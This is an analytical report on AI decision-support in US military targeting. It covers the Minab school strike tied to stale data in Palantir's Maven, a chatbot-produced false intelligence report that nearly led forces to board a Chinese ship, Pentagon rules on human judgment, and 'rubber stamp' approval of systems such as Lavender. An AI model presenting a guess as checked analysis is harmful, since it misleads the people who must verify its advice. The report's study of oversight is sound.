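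The old classification went into Maven, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, had relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to warn them about old or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

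These accounts come from officials who would not be named, and by late September the Pentagon had not released its report. They support the conclusion that bad data passed through Maven and that people trusted the result too readily. They leave other important questions open:

- whether a learned model ranked the school highly or a person selected it from Maven's data;
- whether Claude processed any information about the site;
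- whether the military would have attacked the school if staff had prepared the list by hand.

Wood and colleagues argue that people should name the system they mean instead of blaming "AI" in general, and Minab illustrates why. If the image-recognition model missed the playground, it needs better training, but if no part of Maven compared the old record with new images, the whole process was badly designed. In that case, a hand-written rule that sent any target with a record several years old back to an analyst might have helped more than a better model.

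Staff cuts had also removed a possible check. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Central Command's one remaining team member would have needed about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour days, to spend just ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets. It is uncertain whether a review would have saved the school, but Maven had greatly sped up the production of the target list and not the work of reviewing it properly.

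After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. Staff had wrongly assumed that Maven was doing this. A person familiar with the work told reporters that the function had already caught some anomalies. But it could also encourage staff to rely on the software even more, so the Pentagon would need to measure both the errors it catches and those it misses.

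### The report about a Chinese ship

The error at Minab began with an old record, but in another incident that spring a chatbot apparently created the false information. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report claimed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises CNN's account, which rests on four sources. Armed personnel were ready and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely.

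They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent out the report. One source called it "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war.

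CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific special operations headquarters replied to its questions. It is also unclear which chatbot the analyst used. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions GenAI.mil, a platform the Pentagon had introduced for its staff, but nobody has shown that the analyst used it. The later accounts all repeat CNN's reporting, so they do not confirm it independently. The claim that war was close is one source's opinion. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but China might have responded with only a protest.

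People stopped the operation, so this case can support the argument for human control, but it also shows that people may intervene late. The second use of AI may have been as harmful as the first, because the standard format made a chatbot's guess look like an analyst's checked work. Officers cannot correct for automation bias if they don't know that a machine produced the advice.

In Keating (2026), *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, the former Air Force intelligence officer Jacquelyn Schneider points out that bad analysts failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the information came from. Keating contrasts this with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false, and who at least knew that it came from a computer.

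### What the rules require

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons is a 2023 directive that requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive was still central to the debate in September 2026, when Oliverio reported on it in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

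The directive governs weapons that can select or attack targets with some autonomy, not programs that recommend targets to a person. If an officer accepts a wrong target from Maven and a crew launches a missile at it, people have made the decisions that the directive is meant to reserve for them. The laws of war go further and require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do this at Minab.

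The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to speed up the use of AI. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes its aim of putting leading AI models "directly in the hands" of three million military and civilian staff, at every classification level. Experts told CNN that the government had no single standard for verifying intelligence produced with these tools. The strategy does not repeal the directive, but giving every analyst a chatbot creates many more points at which a machine's error can enter a decision that a person later approves.

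In November 2024, the United States and China stated that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a political statement, not a treaty, and it covers only the final choice. VRYAN would have been compatible with it, because the program only gave the Politburo a score. A learned model could likewise give a president a false warning without violating the statement.

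In early October 2026, Keating reported that Hegseth had just announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee the use of drones and AI. The command could set common standards for checking AI's advice, but creating it does not by itself change the rule on human judgment.

### The dispute over the approval button

Officials who favour these systems stress that people keep the final choice. Ohlund said that AI could improve planning "while still allowing humans to make the final decisions". He and General Claude had seen the software make mistakes, and they wanted officers to check its work. Their case also rests on results, because if a tool really does produce twice as many workable plans as tired people under pressure, refusing to use it could lead to more deaths.

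Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, however, warned that a person's approval may not be enough to ensure control, Oliverio reported. Someone can press an approval button without the time or information to judge the machine's recommendation. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The witnesses included Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA and Joe Chapa, a researcher in applied ethics.

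The two sides can agree about who gave final approval and still disagree about who controlled the decision. One example is Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected members of Hamas during the war in Gaza. The Georgia Tech article cites it as decision support, with people making the final decisions. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system, although it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

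At that error rate, 100 recommendations would contain about ten mistakes. An officer who approved all 100 would prevent none of them. If the officer rejected ten, investigators would still need to know whether those were the mistaken ones. The dispute would be easier to settle in particular cases with records of how long each review took, what independent evidence the officer saw and which recommendations were rejected. The public still has no such records for Minab.
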